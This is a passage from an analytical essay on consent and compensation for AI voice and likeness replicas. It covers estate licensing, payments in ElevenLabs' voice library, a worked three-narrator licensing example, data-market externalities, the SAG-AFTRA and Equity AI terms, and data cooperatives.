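Opt-in can apply to the dead if someone else can consent on their behalf. In the Iconic Marketplace, run by the voice company ElevenLabs, a brand can ask to use the voice of Thomas Edison, Amelia Earhart or Stan Lee. According to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices*, the rights holder must approve each commercial use and sign terms before ElevenLabs generates any audio. Netflix worked with ElevenLabs and Gene Wilder's estate to recreate his voice for a reality show based on Willy Wonka (Prada, 2026, *Netflix Is Using AI to Recreate Gene Wilder's Voice*).

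These approvals show what an heir will accept. Edison died in 1931 and cannot have had a view on voice cloning, so his estate has no wishes of his to follow on the matter. Close relatives may know much more about what the dead person would have wanted. In November 2026 the estate of the comedian Sam Kinison, run by his brother and former manager, signed with a talent agency to use his likeness in an AI avatar (The A.V. Club's *Someone's made an AI Sam Kinison and intends to use it*). His brother probably has a better idea than any company of which jokes Kinison would have hated. But he may also profit from the avatar, and the licence does not show how far each of these influenced his decision. Heirs have some reason to be careful, because a humiliating advertisement would make the next licence worth less.

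### Consent at the moment of upload

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Beloved Afterlives* that asking only whether the dead person agreed is the wrong test. Consent given when someone uploads the recordings settles who may create a replica, but not what should happen when a relative inherits control of it or a private conversation ends up as a public video. They propose *relational authority* instead, meaning that the right to decide is spread among the person, relatives, providers and audiences, and must stay traceable as circumstances change.

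The study examined the public documents of 93 services, including memorial sites, chatbots of the dead and 17 services for pets. In 53, the only check on the represented person's agreement was the uploader's word, and in 12 it was unclear whether there was any check. Only 14 featured people recording themselves before death. Most services, 82 in all, gave little information about how to object. One person did most of the classification, mainly from English-language pages, and some services may have better procedures that they do not publish. But a sister who objects to a chatbot of her brother may have only the public pages to go on.

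Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build an interactive version of him. He clearly consented, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it, and its later answers would depend on models that might change after his death. Joshua Barbeau used old messages to build a chatbot of his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, and there is no public record that she had agreed. When AI videos of the Chinese performer Qiao Renliang spread online in March 2024, his father said nobody had consulted the family and asked for the videos to be removed.

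A companion paper, *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), discusses AI personas that give advice in a dead expert's name. Developers can replace the model and its sources but keep the name, so the expert's reputation supports advice that he can no longer revise or refuse.

These cases show that consent at upload is not enough, but not that it is the wrong place to start. The survey fits this reading, since a quarter of participants still found the plan unacceptable after learning that Catherine had agreed. Shi and DiFranzo accept that consent matters, but would also give relatives and others affected a right to have their objections reviewed, though not individual vetoes. For example, a service might remove one disputed photograph, or pause a voice while it checks who authorised it.

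Their proposal still needs a default. If nobody objects, the replica stays in use, and most relatives will probably never file an objection, just as most people never register a wish. A service could reduce the problem by asking people, while recording them, what should happen after their death if the model changes or their family disagrees. That would help people like Bommer, but not people like Pereira, who were never recorded for a replica.

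### Children

A living child can answer for herself at eighteen. Until then, parents, and under the Senate bill a judge as well, can license her replica, but they decide by their own judgment of what is good for her. A default of no usually only delays her choice, though a child actor would lose the part by waiting. A young child's yes is poor evidence of what she will want as an adult, but parents should take it seriously if a ten-year-old hates the idea of being copied.

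A child who has died can never say whether she wanted a replica. *Generative Ghosts* (2024) describes a South Korean mother, Jang Ji-Sun, who met a virtual-reality version of her dead young daughter, Na-yeon, made for her by a media company. About 19 million people streamed the video. Most participants in the American survey would not have made her choice, since 66.2% said they would refuse if they were Catherine's parents. But Na-yeon was probably too young to have had any view about replicas, so neither an opt-in nor an opt-out default could reflect a preference she actually held. Whether the meeting was right depends on what it did for her mother and whether it needed to be shown to millions of strangers.

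## Payment, competition and the people who did not sign

A company that wants to use a living adult's voice can ask her directly, and it usually does so by offering money. The company can estimate how much she minds from the sum she accepts, but not from a yes alone.

A low fee may only show that the person needs the money, and fees also depend on bargaining skill. Suppose two actors each have a reservation price, or lowest acceptable payment, of $1,000. One has an agent who gets her $4,000, and the other takes the first offer of $1,100. Their fees differ almost fourfold although they mind licensing their voices equally. People also often agree to a fee before anyone knows how much their voice will be used, as the man who voiced the assistant did.

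### How companies pay

ElevenLabs calls the one-off fee the standard model for voice work. The actor records a session, delivers the files and gets paid once. Adam Coy received a one-off fee of $1,000 for a year, and Connor Yeates received €4,600 for three years. Under this model, the actor earns nothing more if the avatar becomes popular, but the company bears the loss if nobody wants it.

Payment by use shares those risks differently. In ElevenLabs' Voice Library, customers generate speech with other people's cloned voices. Under the company's *Voice Library Addendum* (2024), a voice's owner could set her own rate, up to $0.20 per 1,000 characters of text, and customers on free plans could not use voices with custom rates. According to ElevenLabs' *What are custom rates and credit multipliers?*, newly shared voices can no longer have custom rates.

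Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (6 March 2026), the company calculates the voice owner's rate of pay from factors it chooses, such as the customer's subscription and the amount of text. The owner earns nothing when free customers use the voice. When the voice speaks for one of ElevenLabs' AI agents, which hold conversations with a business's customers, the owner gets at most one cent a minute, or $5,256 for a year of nonstop talking on one phone line.

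In mid-2026 ElevenLabs still wrote that creators choose their "price tier", but according to its *Payouts*, the main choice left to a new voice owner that affects her rate is the notice period, which runs from nothing to two years. If she withdraws her voice, customers who already have it can go on using it until the notice period ends, and a longer period can bring a higher rate. Her choice therefore shows a little about how much she values the right to leave at once, since she may have to accept a lower rate to get it. The old system recorded an asking price, though an imperfect one, because owners had reason to ask for more than their minimum and nobody could ask for more than $0.20.

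Most payments are small. In 2025 ElevenLabs listed a base rate of $0.03 per 1,000 characters, or about $0.27 for a ten-minute script. At that rate a voice owner would need about 3,700 scripts, or 617 hours of speech, to earn $1,000. *Kits Creator Voice Library Payment Documentation*, from a marketplace for singing voices, lists $0.20 for each minute a customer downloads, roughly seven times the ElevenLabs rate.

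By about May 2026, ElevenLabs had paid voice owners $22 million, twice the total of six months earlier, and more than 10,400 people were earning. That averages about $2,100 each since the scheme began. Most have probably earned much less, because a few earn a lot. Simon Patrick, an audiobook producer whose voice is in the library as "Christopher", makes a full-time living from it.

Famous people and their estates negotiate each use through ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace, which PYMNTS likens to a talent agency. There is no public price list, so outsiders learn who agreed but not for how much. Some stars are also investors. Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026) names Foxx and Eva Longoria among the new investors in the company, which is valued at $11 billion. An actor with shares in ElevenLabs gains as the library grows, even if other actors lose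 work to it, so her support for licensing is weak evidence of what actors in general want.

People whose recordings end up in training data often get nothing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list 24 major deals and count only 7 that pay the people who created the material. They write that the money from the other 17 goes only to intermediaries such as publishers and platforms. That probably overstates the problem, since their own list marks several of the 17 as unclear or not applicable. Video creators who do get paid usually receive $1 to $4 per minute of footage.

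### The $975 million deal

In January 2026 the comedian Khaby Lame, who has more than 160 million followers on TikTok, agreed to sell his company to Rich Sparkle Holdings of Hong Kong for $975 million. According to Fortune (2026), the sale included the right to develop a "digital twin" that would use his image, voice and behaviour to make new videos in many languages. On 11 January the buyer announced that it had completed the purchase and that live sales could reach $4 billion a year (Rich Sparkle Holdings, *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company*, 2026).

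Lame was to be paid only in shares. TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* reports that Rich Sparkle's share price reached $150 within days and had fallen to $8.52 by April. On 31 March the company said in a filing that the deal had not closed and still needed due diligence and the stock exchange's approval. Several brokers restricted trading in the shares. Two people TheWrap interviewed compared the affair to a "pump and dump", in which insiders talk up a share and then sell it, though one of them doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. Neither side commented. In June, Digiday's *The Rundown* reported that the shares were still down by more than 90% and that Lame was still quiet about the deal.

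The $975 million covered Lame's advertising and online sales business as well as the twin. Rich Sparkle promised to pay with 75 million new shares when it had only about 15 million shares in existence. Lame's side would have owned more than 80% of the enlarged company, so the payment would have been largely a claim on Lame's own business. Edward Klaris, a lawyer who spoke to TheWrap, advised creators in Lame's position to look for guaranteed payments and minimum royalties. A guaranteed cash sum would also have been much better evidence of what a buyer thought the twin was worth.

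### Three narrators and one licence

Many voices are easy to replace with a similar one, whereas nobody else can supply Khaby Lame's face. Suppose a publisher of training videos regularly hires three narrators who sound much alike: a newcomer, a regular and a veteran. It decides to clone one narrator's voice and use the clone for all its videos for a year.

Each narrator expects the publisher to find somebody else if they refuse. Refusing would therefore not save anyone's work, so each considers only how much they would mind being cloned. The lowest price the newcomer would accept is $200, compared with $1,000 for the regular and $5,000 for the veteran. When the publisher invites offers, the newcomer asks for $999, just below the regular's minimum, and gets the licence.

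| | Newcomer | Regular | Veteran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least they would accept to be cloned | $200 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Earlier yearly income from this publisher | $500 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Licence fee | $999 | none | none |
| Change over the year, counting dislike of the clone | +$299 | −$4,000 | −$6,000 |

Everyone answered sincerely, and the newcomer is pleased with the result. But if the three had voted on whether the publisher should clone anyone, the plan would have lost two to one, with the regular and the veteran against it. The publisher's records show only that one person agreed to a license and two asked for too much.

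The newcomer's $999 fee is also a poor guide to her feelings. She would have accepted $200, but competition with the regular set the fee. If the regular had wanted at least $3,000, the newcomer could have charged $2,999 for the same use.

The narrators' losses do not by themselves show that the publisher did something wrong. The publisher used to pay the three narrators $10,500 a year and now pays $999, which saves it $9,501. Together the narrators are $9,701 worse off. The $200 difference is the newcomer's dislike of being cloned, measured in dollars. The publisher gained most of what the narrators lost and may pass some of it on to customers. The narrators also have free time now, which they could spend on other work.

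Economists call a deal's effect on people outside it an externality, and one that works only through prices, like this one, a pecuniary externality. They usually regard pecuniary externalities as a normal part of competition. Few people think a baker should be able to veto a new bakery that takes some of his customers. A vote of three narrators also leaves out the publisher and its customers. But a developer who wants to know what affected people think of voice cloning has learned only that one of the three narrators accepts it, and would be wrong to call the whole arrangement consensual.

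The result depends on the narrators' expectations. If the regular had believed that refusing would preserve the old arrangement, he would have wanted at least $5,000, made up of $1,000 for being cloned and $4,000 for the lost work. Because he expected somebody else to sign if he refused, he was willing to take $1,000.

### How other people's consent lowers a price

Economists have studied a similar effect in markets for personal data. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar model a platform that buys data from its users, where one user's data help predict another's.

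1. Each sister would pay $100 to stop the platform learning all about her habits.
2. The sisters are so alike that data from one reveal 80% of what there is to know about the other.
3. If neither has sold her data, the elder would want $100 for hers.
4. If the younger sells, the elder has already lost $80 worth of privacy. Selling costs her only the last $20 worth, so she will accept $20.
5. The younger reasons in the same way, so the platform can offer each of them $20.

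If both accept, each gives up $100 of privacy for $20. If the data are worth $50 per sister to the platform, it gains $100 and pays $40, ending $60 ahead, while the sisters together end $160 behind. The trade destroys $100 of value overall, even though each sister chose sensibly given what the other did.

The offer fails if each sister expects the other to refuse. But someone on a platform with millions of users can expect many people like her to sell. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that prices in such markets are too low and that people share too much. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and in some cases people would be better off overall if the market closed. They propose a mediator that would remove what each person's data reveal about others before the platform receives the data.

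Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study a firm that buys consumers' data and resells what it learns about demand. They find that as the number of consumers grows, the firm can keep all the value of the information. One person's data adds almost nothing to an estimate based on a million others, so the firm can buy each person's data for almost nothing.

If a narrator's audiobooks made up 20 of the five million hours of audio used to train the Qwen Team's model, they would account for about one part in 250,000. Without them, the model would be practically as good and could still produce a voice rather like hers. The company therefore has little reason to pay her, and she has little to gain by refusing to let it use her recordings.

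In June 2026 the influencer Tana Mongeau shared a video from the voice company Miso Labs and asked why one of its AI characters sounded like her. Miso Labs did not answer Digiday's questions, so it is unclear whether the company had copied her. Gautam Goswami, whose business sells AI replicas to creators, told Digiday that models trained on public material can copy people even when nobody intends it. If he is right, a company could copy someone without knowing whose permission to ask for.

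Licensing a particular voice fits the model less well. When the newcomer signs, the publisher learns nothing about how the regular speaks, so the regular loses work but no privacy. The sisters lost more than the platform gained, whereas the regular's lost income is money the publisher saves. The argument for closing the market is therefore weaker for voice licences than for personal data, and weaker still for celebrities, because no other actor's consent can give a brand Michael Caine's voice.

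Even so, in both markets each person who signs weakens other people's reasons to refuse. More actors may sign each year, at lower prices, because they no longer believe that refusing protects their work, even though they dislike cloning as much as ever. A company that sees this might wrongly conclude that they are getting used to it.

### Does fair licensing settle the matter?

Supporters of licensing can make a good case that it does not wrong actors who lose work to voice clones. Everyone whose voice the company uses has agreed and been paid. No actor has a right to be hired, and one who loses a job to a cheaper rival has no complaint against the rival or the client. It is hard to see why she should have one if the rival supplied a clone instead of performing in person. Mati Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' chief executive, called the Iconic Marketplace a "breakthrough" for ethical sourcing and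 licensing of celebrity content.

Clones also do work that nobody would have hired a person to do. When Simon Patrick's daughter Abby wrote her first novel, a recorded audiobook cost more than $3,000, which the family could not afford, so they used ElevenLabs. Making an audiobook with the company's tools typically costs $100 to $200, according to Publishers Weekly. Narrators lost no work if the family would otherwise have gone without an audiobook.

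Jessica Anne Bogart, who has voiced characters in animated series, told ElevenLabs that she had earned more from its voice library than in the previous five years of acting. Customers who found her clone have also booked her for live sessions. She calls the technology an expansion of the craft rather than a threat. ElevenLabs chose which stories to publish, so hers shows what is possible for a successful voice but is weak evidence about the average one.

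Accarrino, a media consultant, accepts in his commentary *ElevenLabs Launches AI Voice Licensing Marketplace* that consent solves the ethical problem, but writes that it "does nothing to solve the economic problem." He asks what work will be left for actors who are not household names if companies can license Caine's voice at scale. Caine says the technology is about "amplifying" voices, not replacing them. That is plausible for Caine, whose voice brands want because it is his, but less reassuring to someone who reads safety instructions for a lift company.

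A clone also differs from a cheaper human rival because it can take every job at once. A human can be in only one studio at a time, so the jobs she has no time for go to others. If one newcomer agrees to be cloned, the clone could replace every narrator a client uses, and then do the same for other clients.

Recorded music raised the same problem. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, partly because radio stations and jukeboxes were using records in place of live bands. The last big record companies settled in November 1944, agreeing to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. Some of the money from records therefore reached musicians who had never made one. An individual voice licence includes no such payment, because neither the newcomer nor the publisher has a reason to propose paying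 the regular.

Not all working voice actors oppose cloning. Bonnie Optekman, a voice actor in New York, told Accarrino that it is "reasonable to clone your own voice as self-protection and to expand opportunity". She also thinks synthetic voices still cannot give a director the small changes of breath and tone that major commercials need. Both of her reasons for cloning seem sound, but only the second, expanding opportunity, suggests that an actor wants a clone.

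### How much work people have lost

The most concrete case is Saga Communications, an American radio company. Accarrino reports that in July 2025 it replaced the voiceover talent at all 113 of its stations with AI-generated voices. Its chief executive promised that AI would never replace the presenters. This is good evidence that companies do replace people with AI, but Accarrino does not say how many people lost work or whether the new voices came from actors who had agreed to be cloned.

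NAVA's 2026 survey is broader, and 21% of the voice actors in it reported losing work to synthetic voices. But the respondents may not be representative, and an actor often cannot know why a client stopped calling. The survey is fair evidence that the problem is common among voice actors but weak evidence of its size, because someone who lost one $200 job counts the same as someone who lost her main client.

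Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, gathered 1,067 reports of harm from voice actors, internet personalities, political figures and members of the public in the United States. They combined these with 569 recorded incidents and 2,221 Reddit discussions to classify the risks of voice generation. One of their six main categories includes labour. The classification shows that people report such harms, but not how often they happen.

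The low price of synthetic voices is a reason to expect more losses than anyone has measured so far. Accarrino estimates that a synthetic voice costs pennies per use, while an actor costs hundreds or thousands of dollars per session. At those prices, only a client who is very particular about the performance would keep hiring people for routine work.

None of this evidence separates licensed clones from other synthetic voices, including copies made without permission. If most of the lost work went to voices that nobody licensed, stricter licences would do little for the actors, and people like the newcomer would bear little of the blame. Clients could help settle this by reporting where each synthetic voice they use came from and what they would have done without it.

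The last question can be hard to answer even for one person. Brad Barlow, a radio host in Idaho, sells 20 voices through ElevenLabs and uses the library for nearly all the commercials, promotions and station identifiers he produces. He told the company that the tools help people like him, "who don't have a staff". Without them, he might have recorded everything himself or paid an actor for some of it.

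## Unions and data cooperatives that negotiate for their members

None of the three narrators competing for the publisher's licence could have saved the old arrangement by refusing alone. Each expected someone else to sign, so the newcomer sold her clone for $999 and the other two lost their work. A negotiator acting for all three would have refused. Cloning one narrator would cost the group $10,500 a year in fees, plus $200 to make up for the newcomer's dislike of being cloned, but would save the publisher only $10,500, so no licence fee could leave both sides better off. If the clone also let the publisher make extra videos worth $3,000, any fee between $10,700 and $13,500 would suit both sides, and the narrators could share it.

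The negotiator has this power only while the publisher cannot get a suitable voice elsewhere. A fourth narrator outside the group could still sell a clone for $999, and a speech model that is free to use might do the job. A body that bargains for its members therefore needs to represent most of the people whose voices a buyer could use, or to have a law or contract that stops the buyer from bypassing it.

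Unions and data cooperatives can negotiate terms that no member could win alone, without requiring members to give up their own say. For example, a film studio that has signed the actors' union agreement must pay at least the agreed minimum for a replica of any actor, but it still needs that actor's permission.

### Who decides, who is bound and who is paid

Several kinds of organisation negotiate over data or likenesses, and people often mix up their names. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes a data cooperative from a data union and a data trust. The table adds a trade union for comparison.

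| Body | Who decides | Who is bound | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade union | Elected negotiators, then a members' vote | Employers who sign, and everyone who works under the agreement, including people who voted no | Each person who works, plus shared pension and health funds |
| Data union | Negotiators with a mandate from members | Members who joined, and the buyer | Members, as directly as possible |
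| Data trust | Trustees, who follow a founding deed | The trustees, who owe duties to the people the deed names | Whoever the deed names, and often nobody in cash |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each, or a board they elect | Members, for as long as they stay | Members, through services, insights or a share of income |

A data union exists mainly to get a better deal from outsiders, while a data cooperative also runs the pool of data and decides what to do with it. Mendonça and colleagues would reserve the name "cooperative" for organisations that follow the seven traditional principles of the cooperative movement, which include voluntary membership and democratic control. On their account, members keep ownership of their data and the cooperative only looks after the pool.

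A data trust gives a developer the least information about what people want. Its trustees must act in the interests of the people whose data they hold, but they can do so without asking them. Mendonça and colleagues give the example of the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical institution, whose trust manages patient data under strict rules. A patient could be well protected there without ever having expressed a view.

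Trade unions have by far the most experience with likenesses. SAG-AFTRA won its first replica rules for film and television in 2023, and the union's *FAQs on AI* shows how the two levels of consent fit together. A producer must notify an actor at least 48 hours before scanning her, or when it hires her if that is later. It cannot use a background actor's replica to avoid hiring her for days she would otherwise have worked. An actor in a series can consent to several episodes at once, but only if the producer identifies each episode and describes what the replica will do in it.

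If an actor has died and the producer cannot find anyone with authority over her likeness, the producer may ask the union to consent in her place. SAG-AFTRA told members that it would first make sure the producer had searched properly for such a person, and that it expected to set up a way for members to leave instructions. A union officer who has read a member's instructions can represent her wishes much better than a default rule can, though most members will probably leave none.

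The union negotiates separately with other industries, and the terms differ. Its 2025 video-game agreement, which ended a strike of nearly a year, lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. According to the law firm FKKS, ordinary production tools such as noise reduction and pitch adjustment do not trigger the agreement's replica rules. In October 2026, members approved new four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

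### The 2026 film and television agreement

The main agreement with the Hollywood studios runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the agreement's AI terms, many of which close gaps in the 2023 rules.

The 2023 rules gave the fullest protection to replicas that a producer made with the actor's participation, typically by scanning her on set. By 2026 a producer could build a replica from footage it had already shot. The new agreement treats that replica as if the producer had scanned the actor. Without this change, the fullest protection would have applied to fewer and fewer replicas as software improved.

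A producer may alter a performance digitally without asking the actor again, provided the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". A producer could have stretched this by writing a new script afterwards, but now a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day she performed the scene.

Some actors already own a digital replica of themselves, or have another company make one, and license it to a production they never visit. The 2023 agreement required consent and contributions to the union's benefit funds, but left the fee to negotiation. The minimum fee is now the day-performer rate, roughly $1,280 from July 2026, plus residuals (payments for later showings) wherever a live actor would have earned them. The day rate is more than Adam Coy got for a year, but the agreement does not cover avatar companies like the one he dealt with.

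Studios will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub her into another language in productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. Productions that start filming earlier remain exempt, no matter when the studio dubs them.

A producer may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. SAG-AFTRA had told members that, under the 2023 terms, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike to the extent that the actor had already agreed. If an actor consented in March, a producer might have used her replica during a strike in July while she was picketing. No actor could fix this alone, because refusing does little for a strike if the studio has everyone else's replica.

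Before asking to scan someone, a producer must have a business reason it can state, but it does not have to volunteer that reason when hiring them. The rule may discourage studios from scanning everyone in case the scans prove useful, but an actor deciding whether to agree may learn nothing from it.

A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the replica rules in writing, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot withhold approval unreasonably. When Lovo went bankrupt, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were left with a claim against a company that had very little money. An actor whose studio had sold her replica to such a company would still have a claim against the studio.

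Studios must also limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need, and make commercially reasonable efforts to stop unauthorised copying. The 2023 agreement had no rules on storage. Studios may use audition recordings only for casting, and need written consent, given at the time, to make one public. Some of the voice actors whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed had heard their auditions in finished productions, although many of those actors were probably working outside any union agreement.

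### What the union did not win

Under the agreement, a studio must notify the union if it is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public. If the union asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, including any payment. The agreement gives actors no veto over AI training. As the summary words it, this clause would not require a studio to tell the union if it trained a model on its own film library or gave the films to a sister company.

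SAG-AFTRA explained in 2023 that it could not get a ban on AI training in that round of bargaining because courts were still deciding whether training needs permission, and US labour law limits the subjects on which a union can make an employer bargain. The union kept its right to argue that training on its members' work is unlawful. In 2025, advertisers accepted a restriction on training that the studios have not. Under the commercials contracts, as SAG-AFTRA summarised them, nobody may train AI on performers' data without consent, and generating a performance with a replica costs one and a half times the session fee plus the usual payments for use.

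Many actors work in both commercials and television, so they are unlikely to care about training in one and not the other. The difference between the agreements more likely reflects what each group of employers was willing to concede. A developer who read only the film agreement might conclude that actors accept training as long as someone tells their union.

The union also failed to get a payment for synthetic performers. Before the talks, people in the industry expected it to propose a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. Productions using a synthetic performer would pay into a fund the amount a human would have earned for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios resist writing rules for technology they do not yet use.

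Studios agreed that they do not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define. They must notify the union and bargain, and show that the synthetic performer adds value over both a real actor in person and a replica of that actor. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can award more than a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, and that delay may deter a producer with a booked soundstage more than the damages would.

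### Data cooperatives and community licences

Data cooperatives have a shorter record and much less money than unions. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, stores health data for its account holders, who decide study by study whether researchers may use it. Anyone who buys a share becomes a member with one vote in the general assembly, and an ethics committee reviews proposed studies. In one project, thousands of people logged their hay fever symptoms for researchers at Bern's university hospital. MIDATA does not pay people for their data and reinvests its research earnings in the platform.

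The MIDATA cooperative sets the rules and screens the requests, while account holders still say yes or no to each study. Because they aren't paid, their consent is easier to interpret than most consent in licensing, since nobody agrees out of a need for money. The lack of payment also means that MIDATA learns nothing about what price they would accept.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read phrases aloud. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to build speech recognition for the language. It keeps the recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, and acts as their guardian without claiming to own them. It grants access only for projects that respect Māori values and return the benefits to Māori people, and it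 has turned down outside companies that wanted to buy the data. Its language technology has depended heavily on public money, including a government research grant of NZ$13 million over seven years.

This is a community licence rather than a cooperative in Mendonça and colleagues' sense, because the people who read the phrases do not each have a vote. It can express preferences that individual consent cannot, since many speakers might happily sell an hour of their own speech and yet not want a foreign company to sell Māori people access to their own language. But the guardians decide what counts as a benefit, so a speaker who thought a large company's free translation app would help the language most would have to persuade them.

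The Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in 2025, lets communities and organisations publish datasets on terms they choose. Many of the datasets are recordings of speech in languages that large AI companies serve badly. The organisation that uploads the recordings sets the terms, so how well those terms reflect the speakers' wishes depends on how the organisation chose them.

No established cooperative appears to license its members' voice clones or faces to AI companies. Two art projects come closest. In 2021 the musician Holly Herndon released Holly+, a model of her own singing voice, and invited an online group to vote on which works made with it should be official. The maker of an approved work received half the proceeds, the group 40% and Herndon 10%. In 2024 Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 British community choirs for an exhibition at London's Serpentine gallery. The project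 included an experimental data trust meant to give the singers a say in how others use the recordings.

Likeness cooperatives are rare because a brand that wants a particular face gains nothing from the other members' faces. Pooling is more useful for health records, which become more valuable when thousands of people combine them, and for choirs, whose buyers want the combined sound. Suppose 100 narrators set up a cooperative voice library, and five popular voices bring in 80% of the income. The members might well vote to put 30% of all income into a fund for narrators who lose work. The five could then earn more by leaving for ElevenLabs.

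### The Data Governance Act

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, defines data cooperatives as organisations whose members are individuals, one-person businesses or small firms. Their main aims must include helping members make informed choices before they consent, discussing which purposes and conditions would best serve them, and negotiating terms on their behalf. The act's preamble adds that individuals cannot waive their rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, which are personal. A cooperative can therefore bargain over the terms on which its members' voice recordings are used, but where that use depends on consent, each member must still give it and can withdraw it.

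A cooperative that offers such a service must notify a national authority, run it through a separate legal entity, and not use the data for its own purposes. These rules are meant to stop a middleman from competing with the people it serves, but they create a lot of administrative work for 200 narrators. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the act, moving a shorter set of rules into another law, the Data Act, and making registration voluntary. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change. Lighter rules would make it cheaper to start a cooperative, but they would not oblige an AI company to negotiate with one, and neither does the present act.

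### How well votes report what members want

Ratification votes seem like excellent evidence of members' preferences because they ask the people affected about real terms and the results have consequences, but turnout can be low. According to Screen Daily, 91.4% of voters approved the 2026 film and television agreement, but only 19.3% of eligible members voted. Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland, the union's president and chief negotiator, told members at the time that the 2023 agreement, reached after the strike, had passed with 78.33% of the vote on a turnout of 38.15%.

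| Vote | Question | Turnout | Yes, among voters | Yes, among all eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA, 2023 | Accept the whole contract? | 38.15% | 78.33% | 29.9% |
| SAG-AFTRA, 2026 | Accept the whole contract? | 19.3% | 91.4% | 17.6% |
| Equity, December 2025 | Would you refuse scans to get adequate AI protections? | 75% | 99.6% | about 75% |

The approval rate rose between the two American votes, but the share of eligible members who voted yes fell from 30% to under 18%. Some who didn't vote were surely content. Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, wrote that everyone expected the deal to pass, and people seldom bother to vote when they know the result. Others may have given up on changing anything. As with any default, not voting counted as accepting whatever the voters decided.

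Members also had to accept or reject the 2026 package as a whole. It included 3% annual pay rises, higher streaming residuals, a parental leave fund and a merger of two pension plans. Members who had worked under both plans sometimes failed to qualify for benefits because their contributions were split, which the Miami Herald (2026) called a major sticking point.

In a hypothetical union of 100 members, each member compares a package with what she would expect from further negotiation.

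| Members | Pay and pensions | AI terms | Whole package | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +$2,000 | −$500 | +$1,500 | Yes |
| 30 | +$2,000 | −$3,000 | −$1,000 | No |
| 30 | +$1,000 | +$500 | +$1,500 | Yes |

A package could pass by 70 votes to 30 even if the same people would reject its AI terms by 70 to 30 in a separate vote. Nothing suggests that SAG-AFTRA's members were divided this way, but the 91.4% vote for the package doesn't rule it out.

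In December 2025 Equity, the British performers' union, held a separate vote on AI. It asked members who had worked under its agreement with the producers' trade body, Pact, whether they were ready to refuse on-set scans in order to win "adequate AI protections". The law firm Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* reports that 99.6% of voters said yes, and Screen Daily puts turnout at 75% of 7,746 eligible performers. This result is far better evidence that performers care about AI than the American vote is.

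The ballot was non-binding and Equity was using it as a threat, so a member who would gladly be scanned for a decent fee had good reason to vote yes to strengthen the union's bargaining position. A yes vote therefore isn't evidence that a member objects to being scanned. Voters could also interpret "adequate" protections differently, much as respondents to NAVA's survey could interpret "created ethically" differently.

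The threat seems to have helped. In November 2026 Equity recommended a three-year offer from Pact. Under it, producers could get consent for only one project at a time, according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026). As in the American agreement, they could not use replicas that require consent while a strike was on. But the ballot that opened on 16 November combined these terms with pay rises of 24% on the biggest films and 9% in television, limits on audition tapes and new rules on harassment (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). Almost 8,000 members could vote, including, for the first time, all featured artists and stunt performers. A yes vote on this package would reveal much less about members' views on AI than the ballot a year earlier did.

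Unions also learn what their members want outside of ratification votes. Before the 2026 talks, SAG-AFTRA held meetings around the country that produced "a very long list of proposals", according to the union magazine's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Such a list would probably be more useful to an AI developer than the ratification result if it recorded how many people backed each item and what they would give up for it. Unions have good reason to keep such a record private, since an employer who knew which demands members cared least about would refuse those.

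Representation also obscures the prices that members would accept individually. If studios must pay at least about $1,280 for a day's use of a replica, nobody finds out which actors would have accepted $300. But the actors' answers are better evidence of what they want. An actor who knows that the studio cannot get someone else for half the price has less reason to agree out of fear.

The largest advantage of a union over individual offers is that its members can say what rules they want. An actor can't express, by accepting or declining a licence, that no studio should replace strikers with replicas, or that she would refuse scans if everyone else did. The writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* who reject AI licensing as a shared tactic have preferences of this kind. Equity's ballot recorded one that no series of offers to individual actors would have revealed.

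### Outvoted members and people with no vote

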